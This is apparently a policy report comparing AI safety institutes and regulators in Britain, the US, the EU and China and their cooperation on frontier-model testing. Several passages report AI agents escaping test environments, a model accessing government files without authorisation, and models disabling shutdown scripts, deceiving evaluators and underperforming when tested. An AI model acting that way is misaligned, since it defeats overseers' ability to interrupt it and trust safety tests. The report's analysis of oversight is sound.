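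A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer might delay its British launch rather than give testers access that the White House had asked it to refuse. The British government also wants more than test access from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to support its planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government could still regulate these companies, but it would have more to lose in a dispute.

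### What the EU AI Office can demand, test and fine

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. These models can do many different tasks, and companies build other products on them. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

All developers of general-purpose models must keep certain technical information and give it to the authorities or to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks,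 harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Commission can enforce these duties in several steps, though it need not use all of them:

1. It asks a developer for documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. The request has to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
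3. It can order the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
4. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. UK AISI needs the developer's consent to do the same.

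The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the products built on them, such as a chatbot made by the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. A foreign government therefore needs to talk to the AI Office about a frontier model, but may need to talk to French authorities about an AI system in a French hospital.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In some requests, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The recipients of these requests included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, though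 the Commission did not name them. The office sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training material.

These requests may have been less forceful than the list of powers suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In a related procedure for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the same rule applied here, the AI Office began with questions that companies could refuse and kept stricter methods in reserve.

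The Commission began to speak much more firmly in public in September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments in several incidents. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists that it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models where necessary. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

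The AI Office is still building its capacity to test. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' claims, and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The EU has the power to act on test findings, which Britain's experienced testers lack, but it is still setting up its test environments.

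Politics may restrain the Commission more than the law does. In July, when the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described this dispute shortly before the new powers took effect. A recall of an American frontier model would probably provoke a stronger reaction, and the Commission would have to weigh the model's danger against the damage to trade.

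Some campaigners fear that the Commission will be too timid. SaferAI and other organisations urged it to use its powers early, and SaferAI's Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The Commission told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The two approaches are compatible if companies believe that the Commission will eventually penalise those that do not cooperate.

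### Why a regulator is a different partner

Suppose British testers find a serious fault in an American model two weeks before its release. With the right prompt, it gives an inexperienced attacker a working plan for breaking into a water company. The testers tell the developer, which adds a filter and lets them test again. The developer has gained from being open, and nobody has punished it for the fault.

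The British institute would like to warn its colleagues at the EU's AI Office about the finding. But once the AI Office has it, the office may have to ask the developer for documents, and the finding may become evidence in a case that ends with a fine. Because of this risk, the developer might let the British institute test its next model only if the institute promises not to share the results with the AI Office. The institute would then have to choose between access to the company and cooperation with the EU.

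If the AI Office had found the fault first, the developer could not end the relationship and keep selling the model in Europe. It would have to answer the office's questions and make the corrections it ordered. But its lawyers would probably write the answers, and its engineers would be less likely to mention a second fault that nobody had asked about. The AI Office might also not be able to share what it had learned, because information a company gives up under legal pressure usually comes with duties of confidentiality.

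A regulator is therefore likely to be a worse partner for exchanging early, informal findings, but it is a better one for an agreement that requires action. If two governments agree that nobody should sell a model with a certain dangerous capability, the EU can use the AI Act to keep such a model off its market, provided the Act covers the danger. The British institute can only recommend that a developer hold the model back.

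The difference is smaller in practice than in law. Regulators also depend on cooperation, because a developer's engineers understand a new model better than EU officials do. Many developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they follow the law. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign and has to show compliance in other ways. In Britain, developers know that the government could still ask Parliament for stronger powers if it is dissatisfied with them.

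The EU's new test environments will give some evidence on whether legal powers make developers less open. Companies have given CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards turned off. If they do the same for the AI Office, the fear that a regulator will get only limited cooperation would look exaggerated. If they offer only the public version and some documents, voluntary institutes will remain the better source of information about what models can do.

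The threat to recall a model is also weaker when the model is not for sale in Europe. Mythos 5.1, for example, went only to American organisations at first. The AI Office might have little leverage to demand a test of such a model, which could still harm Europeans if it escaped or if somebody misused it. European officials would then need help from the US government, as the British did.

### Smaller institutes, and countries without a clear one

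Where a government gave the job of testing AI to an existing organisation, the "institute" may be mainly a name under which people who work elsewhere coordinate. It can still help by giving other governments a single contact. But that contact may have to consult several organisations, which may have their own budgets and priorities, before agreeing to a joint test.

Japan plans to use other institutes' methods, so it has no competing method to defend and is a natural partner for a common testing procedure. But it would be less able to check independently whether a method from Britain or the United States was sound.

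Singapore's government partnered with UK AISI before it had presented an institute of its own, so cooperation can begin with a government department and move to an institute later. Canada's institute is also abbreviated as CAISI, so a document from between June 2025 and September 2026 that mentions "CAISI" may mean either the Canadian or the American body.

The network of institutes has also included governments that don't have one, such as Australia's. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. This gave Australia an urgent reason to talk to OpenAI and the US government, whether or not it could test frontier models. In such an incident, the most useful Australian counterpart would be someone who can secure the website and obtain records from OpenAI.

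French testers can work with foreign institutes, but because France is in the EU, the EU's AI Office enforces the law on general-purpose models, including those of the French developer Mistral AI. A negotiator dealing with France, South Korea, Singapore, Canada or India would first want to know whether that country's representatives run tests themselves, coordinate others who do, or speak for the ministry that would have to act on the results.

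### Whom each body can speak for abroad

UK AISI can speak with authority about its own tests and, through its director, about what Britain wants from international cooperation. It can commit its staff to a joint project, publish a method or offer training. It cannot promise how an American developer will behave, and ministers would have to approve any agreement that bound Britain.

Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" between countries on AI. Britain has some advantages in that role. Its institute is better funded than any other, and in 2027 it will chair the G20, which includes both China and the United States. But British testers have freer access to Chinese open-weight models than to unreleased American ones. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Britain could investigate both countries' models equally closely, and whether it would publish a finding that embarrassed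 Washington.

The AI Office represents a market of 27 countries and has legal power over AI developers. It can tell a foreign government which models may be sold in the EU and on what conditions. It cannot speak for the member states' armed forces or intelligence agencies, because the EU treaties leave national security to national governments. Talks about models that help people attack power grids would probably need both the AI Office, for its power over developers, and officials from several member states who know how well their countries could withstand such an attack.

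The smaller institutes can represent their governments in work on shared methods and make a common standard more credible by adopting it. They have less to offer in negotiations about model releases, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Even Britain and the EU can influence those developers mainly by controlling access to their markets and giving useful advice. A foreign government that wants an American company to delay a model worldwide, not only in Europe, has to persuade the company or the US government.

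## Which body is China's equivalent?

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) abroad as its AI safety institute. CnAISDA is a network of eight universities, laboratories and think tanks. It can put China's views to foreign institutes and invite their experts to workshops, but it does not test models itself and cannot give orders to developers. Other bodies have the power to give such orders, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which already makes companies register and test models before release. A foreign government therefore has several possible counterparts in China, and the right one depends on the subject of the talks.

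Outsiders can't easily see how these bodies relate to each other. One of the most detailed guides is Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which he wrote after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, describes parts of his guide as informed speculation, and some of what he reports is hearsay.

### From San Francisco to Paris

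*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how the idea of a Chinese institute spread. In June 2024, several Chinese experts welcomed the idea on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference. The next month, the Communist Party's leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify which risks it should cover.

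According to Sheehan, China did not want to be left out of the network of institutes due to meet in San Francisco that November, and foreign contacts said it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. But the organisers invited Kenya and Australia even though neither had an institute, so the lack of one is unlikely to be the whole reason for China's absence.

*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists other explanations that observers discussed in private. The Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, or the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Some Chinese experts attended individual meetings in San Francisco, but China was not a member of the network.

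Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the new institute during the summer and autumn of 2024. He names neither the competitors nor his informants, so this is hearsay, though it partly fits what outsiders could see. New AI safety institutes opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September, and websites appeared for a purported national one. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". But this rivalry was between research institutions, and it does not show which ministries, if any, backed them.

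China chose an association of existing organisations, CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from choosing one organisation over the others. A new agency would also have needed a parent ministry, and the bureaucracy apparently could not agree on one. Canada, France and India had also spread the work across existing organisations, so CnAISDA is not unusual in being a network.

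CnAISDA's members launched the association on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue Lan, a policy expert who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. According to I-AIIG's report on the event, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the members founded CnAISDA with the government's support.

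At the launch, CnAISDA shared a proposal for international cooperation in which the United Nations would be the main forum and AI safety institutes would exchange good practice. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings without mentioning thresholds. Diplomats would need to clarify whether CnAISDA meant to propose thresholds before trying to negotiate them.

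The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety," the reverse of the English order. DigiChina adds that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. A Chinese official who agrees to discuss "AI safety" may therefore have a much wider range of subjects in mind than the Americans do.

### Eight members and no staff of its own

Two of the eight members are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two belong to the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank.

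Unlike the other bodies in CnAISDA, CCID has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent the "development" half of CnAISDA's name.

The association is less prominent than its best-known figures. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, gives it scientific standing. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public voice, although its website did not list her when Singer and colleagues studied it. Zeng Yi has briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

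When DigiChina looked at the association just before its launch, no director had been announced. In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Elmgren, Singer and Guest, found that the association still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

CnAISDA's link to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, is only partly confirmed. Elmgren and colleagues report that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Sheehan says that he and others "were told" CnAISDA is under the NDRC, but this is hearsay. Singer and colleagues had also thought the NDRC might be the department behind it, but their view may not be independent of Sheehan's, because they thank him for commenting on drafts of their paper.

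CnAISDA is not a direct equivalent of CAISI because, unlike CAISI, it does not employ people who test models. If CAISI wanted a second opinion on its results for DeepSeek V4, CnAISDA would have to pass the request to one of its members. CnAISDA is also not formally part of China's government, whereas CAISI is clearly part of the US government.

### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

Most of CnAISDA's known activity has been at the World AI Conference, held every July in Shanghai. In 2025 it organised panels there on subjects such as technical verification and risks from AI agents. It also put its name to safety commitments that an industry alliance linked to CAICT had first released in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the original version.

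Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader disputed this in a comment under their article. The reader said that the new document was only a plan for future work, that companies had not yet been asked to sign it, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the first commitments. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had changed its mind.

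CnAISDA was much less visible at the next summit, in India in February 2026. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science, spoke for China, and I-AIIG's account of the summit (2026) mentions Tsinghua experts but not CnAISDA. In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the think tank IAPS described China's participation as noticeably more muted than in Paris.

In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including members of British and American delegations to the conference and science officials from foreign embassies, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation and named misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks from frontier AI.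 Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, and what role AI safety institutes should play.

A workshop like this is useful for comparing methods, and the guest list suggests that foreigners consider CnAISDA worth visiting. But the presentations covered work by Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, not any tests by CnAISDA.

CnAISDA may also face competition from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That seems only partly right, because an international organisation could take over much of China's AI diplomacy but would have other members and could not simply speak for China. In July 2026, I-AIIG still described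 CnAISDA as China's representative in dealings with other countries' institutes.

### The laboratories that do the testing

Several of CnAISDA's members test models themselves. Between them, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI look for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, and for dangers that also worry foreign institutes, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

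Shanghai AI Laboratory's published work is the closest to that of CAISI and UK AISI. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The analysis covered risks that Chinese testers had rarely studied, such as strategic deception and help with weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered both the risks and the methods closer to those in American and British evaluations.

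The laboratory used Inspect, the British software toolkit that CAISI also uses. Sharing a toolkit would make a technical exchange easier, because each side could rerun the other's tests without first rebuilding them. The two sides would still have to agree on test conditions such as token budgets.

CAICT is closer to the government and to industry. It advises the industry ministry, tests and certifies AI products, and published a framework for AI security in 2018. Through its link to the alliance behind the 17 companies' commitments, it can ask developers what they do in practice. CAICT may therefore be the better partner for discussing how companies apply a standard, while the Shanghai laboratory has more to offer on testing for rare but severe dangers.

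China's testers publish unfavourable findings about Chinese technology. A major state-affiliated think tank examined coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*.

Zeng Yi runs a separate body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI. It does for the city of Beijing roughly what an AI safety institute does for a country, and appears to evaluate Chinese models. DigiChina noticed that neither Beijing-AISI nor a similar institute in Shanghai was on CnAISDA's list of members. CnAISDA's website still lists Zeng as an expert, and his other employer, the Institute of Automation, is a member. A foreign visitor could easily mistake Beijing-AISI for the national institute because of its name.

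Foreign institutes can also deal directly with the laboratories that test models. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This avoids the question of CnAISDA's role, but a laboratory can represent only itself.

### Which part of the state handles which subject

Sheehan recommends different counterparts for different subjects. The last column of the table combines his reservations with what follows from each body's role.

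| Subject of the talks | Chinese body | Why it is suitable | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests and standards for frontier models | CAC, with its standards committee TC260 and cybersecurity centre CNCERT | Writes and enforces China's binding AI rules | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy across ministries | Its coordinating role is not public, and may not work well |
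| Long-term trends in AI | Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on science | Only an indirect role in regulation |
| Practical uses of AI and industry standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees CAICT and industry standards bodies | Supports CAC's AI rules but does not lead on them |
| International rules | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads China's AI diplomacy | Does not regulate or test models |

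CAC has the most direct power over models. It is the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Sheehan thinks CAC would be a good choice to lead a working group on testing but is unlikely to lead a whole delegation, because it is a party body that deals mainly with domestic matters.

Sheehan considers the NDRC a more natural choice to lead a delegation. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy but never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a working group of several ministries, but he could not confirm it. Official documents provide firmer evidence of the NDRC's influence. It has been the second-listed signatory of important AI regulations since mid-2023, and it leads the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy.

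The NDRC also has a useful personal connection to economic talks with the US. Its former head, He Lifeng, is now a vice premier and the usual counterpart of the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in those talks. One of He's protégés runs the NDRC today.

The science ministry sent a vice minister to Bletchley in 2023 and later sent one to India. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has also been the office of a party commission on science and technology. People in China have told Sheehan that it is supposed to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office. He is unsure how far the comparison holds, because the ministry has a more direct role in funding research. It would be the right body to tell where American scientists think AI is heading, but not the right one to negotiate a testing rule with.

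Within China's foreign ministry, the arms-control department coordinates AI policy, and its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The department matches the US State Department's arms-control bureau fairly well, but neither has any authority over the companies that build frontier models. Their diplomats could therefore agree on a text that neither body could carry out.

The table leaves out the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Sheehan says it takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, which makes it the closest Chinese equivalent of the US National Security Agency in this field. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The ministry may well know more than any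 other Chinese body about what these models can do in an attack, but like the NSA, it is an unlikely partner for early technical talks.

### What CAC's compulsory filing tests

Companies in China must register AI models with CAC and test them before release. This gives developers a legal reason to submit to CAC's testing, which they don't have with CAISI. But CAC built the system mainly to protect what it calls "content security", by keeping AI from weakening China's existing controls on what people can read and write online.

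China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to carry out safety evaluations, which focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive output. Technical standards set out how to run the tests. A company could file a chatbot that passes them but still gives a skilled intruder useful help with attacking a power grid, if nobody had tested for that.

CAC and CAISI may even disagree about what a good result is. CAISI counts it as a fault when a Chinese model repeats Communist Party narratives, while CAC tests models to stop them from undermining the party's control of information. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy one could do worse with the other. Any talks on shared tests would go better if both sides left out political content.

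Sheehan says that over the past two years or so, CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to look at psychological harm, cyberattacks using AI and the risks of agents. In May 2026, CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final decision.

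China has started drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first such standard in the world. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape a test environment and attack real systems.

It is unclear how much of this has reached the compulsory filing. A policy can require developers to control their agents without making them prove to CAC that a model cannot help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If CAC added tests for these risks, it could use an existing procedure to make companies take them.

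### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under CAC, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework every September. The Framework lists the risks of AI and recommends ways to deal with them. It does not bind companies directly, but it shows what the drafters expect to regulate. Sheehan describes the list of risks in version 2.0 as the roadmap for new technical standards.

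TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. Compared with the first version, it had a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), published two months after version 2.0, pointed out that the Framework recognised two routes to catastrophe: somebody using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and an AI system escaping its creators, acquiring resources, copying itself and gaining power.

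Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. In its announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua lists a CAC technical centre among the organisations that prepared this version. In the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that progress might outrun people's ability to predict and control it.

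TC260 treats loss of control both as a long-term danger to society and as a fault that models already show. It lists faults such as taking system privileges and outside resources without permission, getting round security measures, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models altering or disabling a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately doing worse when they recognised a test, and breaking out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores.

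TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests. CAISI's practices for control incidents, published a month later, describe much the same problem. It would be a promising first subject for an exchange between the two technical bodies.

The Framework is less convincing as evidence of what China can test, because TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports, not to its own tests. TC260 could take a foreign finding seriously without being able to reproduce it.

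Loss of control is not the government's main concern either. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. But when journalists asked about American warnings in September, the foreign ministry's spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and referred to the new Framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Discussion of the subject is no longer limited to a small group of scientists.

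American negotiators could not simply adopt the whole Framework as a common list of risks. TC260 includes the export controls of "individual countries" among the risks to AI safety because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, calls this the most notable clause. Two governments can therefore both promise to reduce "AI safety risks" and mean different things.

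### Those who can talk and those who can decide

Sheehan sees the same tension throughout the Chinese system. The people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. CnAISDA and CAC fit this pattern. Yao, Xue and Fu have spent years in international discussions, but none of them can block a model's release. CAC can make rules for developers but, as far as Sheehan knows, has had little contact with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions.

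The first half of his observation needs qualification, because influence in China does not depend only on formal office. Academics often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and Xue is an adviser to the State Council. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the experts around CnAISDA may be shaping the leadership's views. The timing is consistent with that, but the leaders had other advisers and could have reached the same conclusion without CnAISDA's experts.

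The second half has exceptions too. He Lifeng has power and long experience negotiating with Americans, though on trade. The first official dialogue on AI between the Trump administration and China took place within the two countries' economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). CAC also has some experience, though it is limited. It dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, and it hosts the annual World Internet Conference. Its inclination to talk is harder to judge, because there is no public record of CAC turning down a serious American offer of technical talks.

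China has a regulator that can require tests, but the country's best-known work on frontier risks takes place in laboratories outside that regulator. China could narrow this gap between expertise and authority by connecting existing bodies. The United States would probably need a new law to narrow its own gap, because nobody there has a general power to delay a release.

Some of these connections already exist. CNCERT, the cybersecurity centre under CAC, joined BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory on an industry committee for AI security, as Gao reported in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. Zeng Yi and staff from CAICT contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

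The most important connection may be TC260's new working group on AI safety, WG9. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become central to how the Chinese state deals with frontier risks. If WG9 turned the Shanghai laboratory's tests into a compulsory standard, CAC would have both the test and the power to require it. WG9 would then be a better technical counterpart for CAISI than CnAISDA is, if CAC let the group's members talk to Americans.

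Until then, an urgent warning would have to pass through several officials and agencies. Suppose CAISI learns that a Chinese model due for release next week can attack a power grid. CnAISDA could find a laboratory to repeat the test, but neither could make the developer delay the release. CAC might be able to, but an American negotiator should ask whether its powers cover a model that the company offers for download abroad. Bessent could call He Lifeng, the Chinese leader he knows best. But CAC answers to Cai Qi's commission, so He Lifeng might need to persuade another member of the leadership before anyone contacted the company.

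## How well have the institutes of friendly governments worked together?

UK AISI and CAISI have tested models together since 2024, and their partnership survived a change of US president and new names for both institutes. A wider network of institutes has mainly compared methods. Neither arrangement gave British testers a right to see American models, and American restrictions twice put their access in doubt in 2026.

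### The memorandum of April 2024

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the institutes intended to do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
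- do technical research together and explore exchanges of staff;
- share information from all their activities, within the limits of national laws and of contracts.

The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other". The summary is less definite, describing intentions without a budget or deadline.

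The limit on sharing information matters because the institutes see unreleased models only under agreements with developers. If a company had shown a model only to CAISI and required confidentiality, CAISI might have been unable to tell the British institute what it found. It was simpler for a developer to deal with both institutes. When CAISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it planned to give the two companies safety feedback in close collaboration with the British institute.

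### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the institutes published joint tests of two models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both tests went further than the memorandum's minimum, because the testers had access to the models before the public did. The institutes told the developers their findings before release, and published their reports four weeks after Sonnet came out and about two weeks after o1 did.

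The US and UK institutes' testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only partly joint. Each institute used its own tasks, and the two then worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the exercise parallel testing, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* said that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests".

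CAISI and its British counterpart did share the basic design of their AI agents, which they described in their technical report on Sonnet under their earlier names (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers' software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposes a command, the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time. To test o1, CAISI also adapted a public set of hacking challenges to work with Inspect, the British toolkit.

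CAISI mainly used public tests, such as 40 challenges from hacking competitions and multiple-choice questions about practical biology. UK AISI also used private ones, including 32 of its 47 hacking challenges. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber experts read records of the models' attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

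Only CAISI published biology results. It found that Sonnet performed well below human experts on most questions, but with software tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models. It may have shared them privately with CAISI, so the published reports are probably an incomplete record of what the two institutes told each other.

The table shows the main scores from both exercises. The figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model.

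| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| CAISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

One of these figures differs between two official documents. NIST's summary gives o1's score on the British apprentice tasks as 36%, which would put it ten points behind the best comparison model. The technical report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives 46% for both models, and the table uses that figure. Sonnet had scored 36% the month before, so the summary may contain a copying error.

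### Why two institutes get different numbers

The institutes got compatible results on Sonnet's ability to hack, although Sonnet scored below the best comparison model on CAISI's challenges and above it on UK AISI's. Both samples were small, and the tasks differed. On CAISI's 40 challenges, Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The standard error of a score like this is about √(0.35 × 0.65/40), or 7.5 percentage points, so a difference of one challenge means very little.

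How successes are counted can make a larger difference. In the o1 exercise, CAISI gave each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge. The o1 model solved 45% of the challenges at least once but succeeded in only 35% of its attempts. Two institutes with identical test records could therefore publish accurate scores ten percentage points apart.

The comparison models offer a rough check on how stable the measurements were. In December, the testers compared o1 with the new Sonnet and the three models they had compared Sonnet with in November. The best of these four scored 46% on UK AISI's apprentice tasks, although none had scored above 36% a month earlier. On CAISI's machine-learning test, Sonnet had scored 57% in November, but the best of the four scored only 49% in December.

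These appear to be the same tests. The institutes may have changed the tasks, the agents or the number of attempts, and CAISI may have left Sonnet out of the later machine-learning comparison. Still, if one institute's figures for the same models can move by about ten points in a month, negotiators shouldn't read much into a gap of that size between figures from two countries' institutes.

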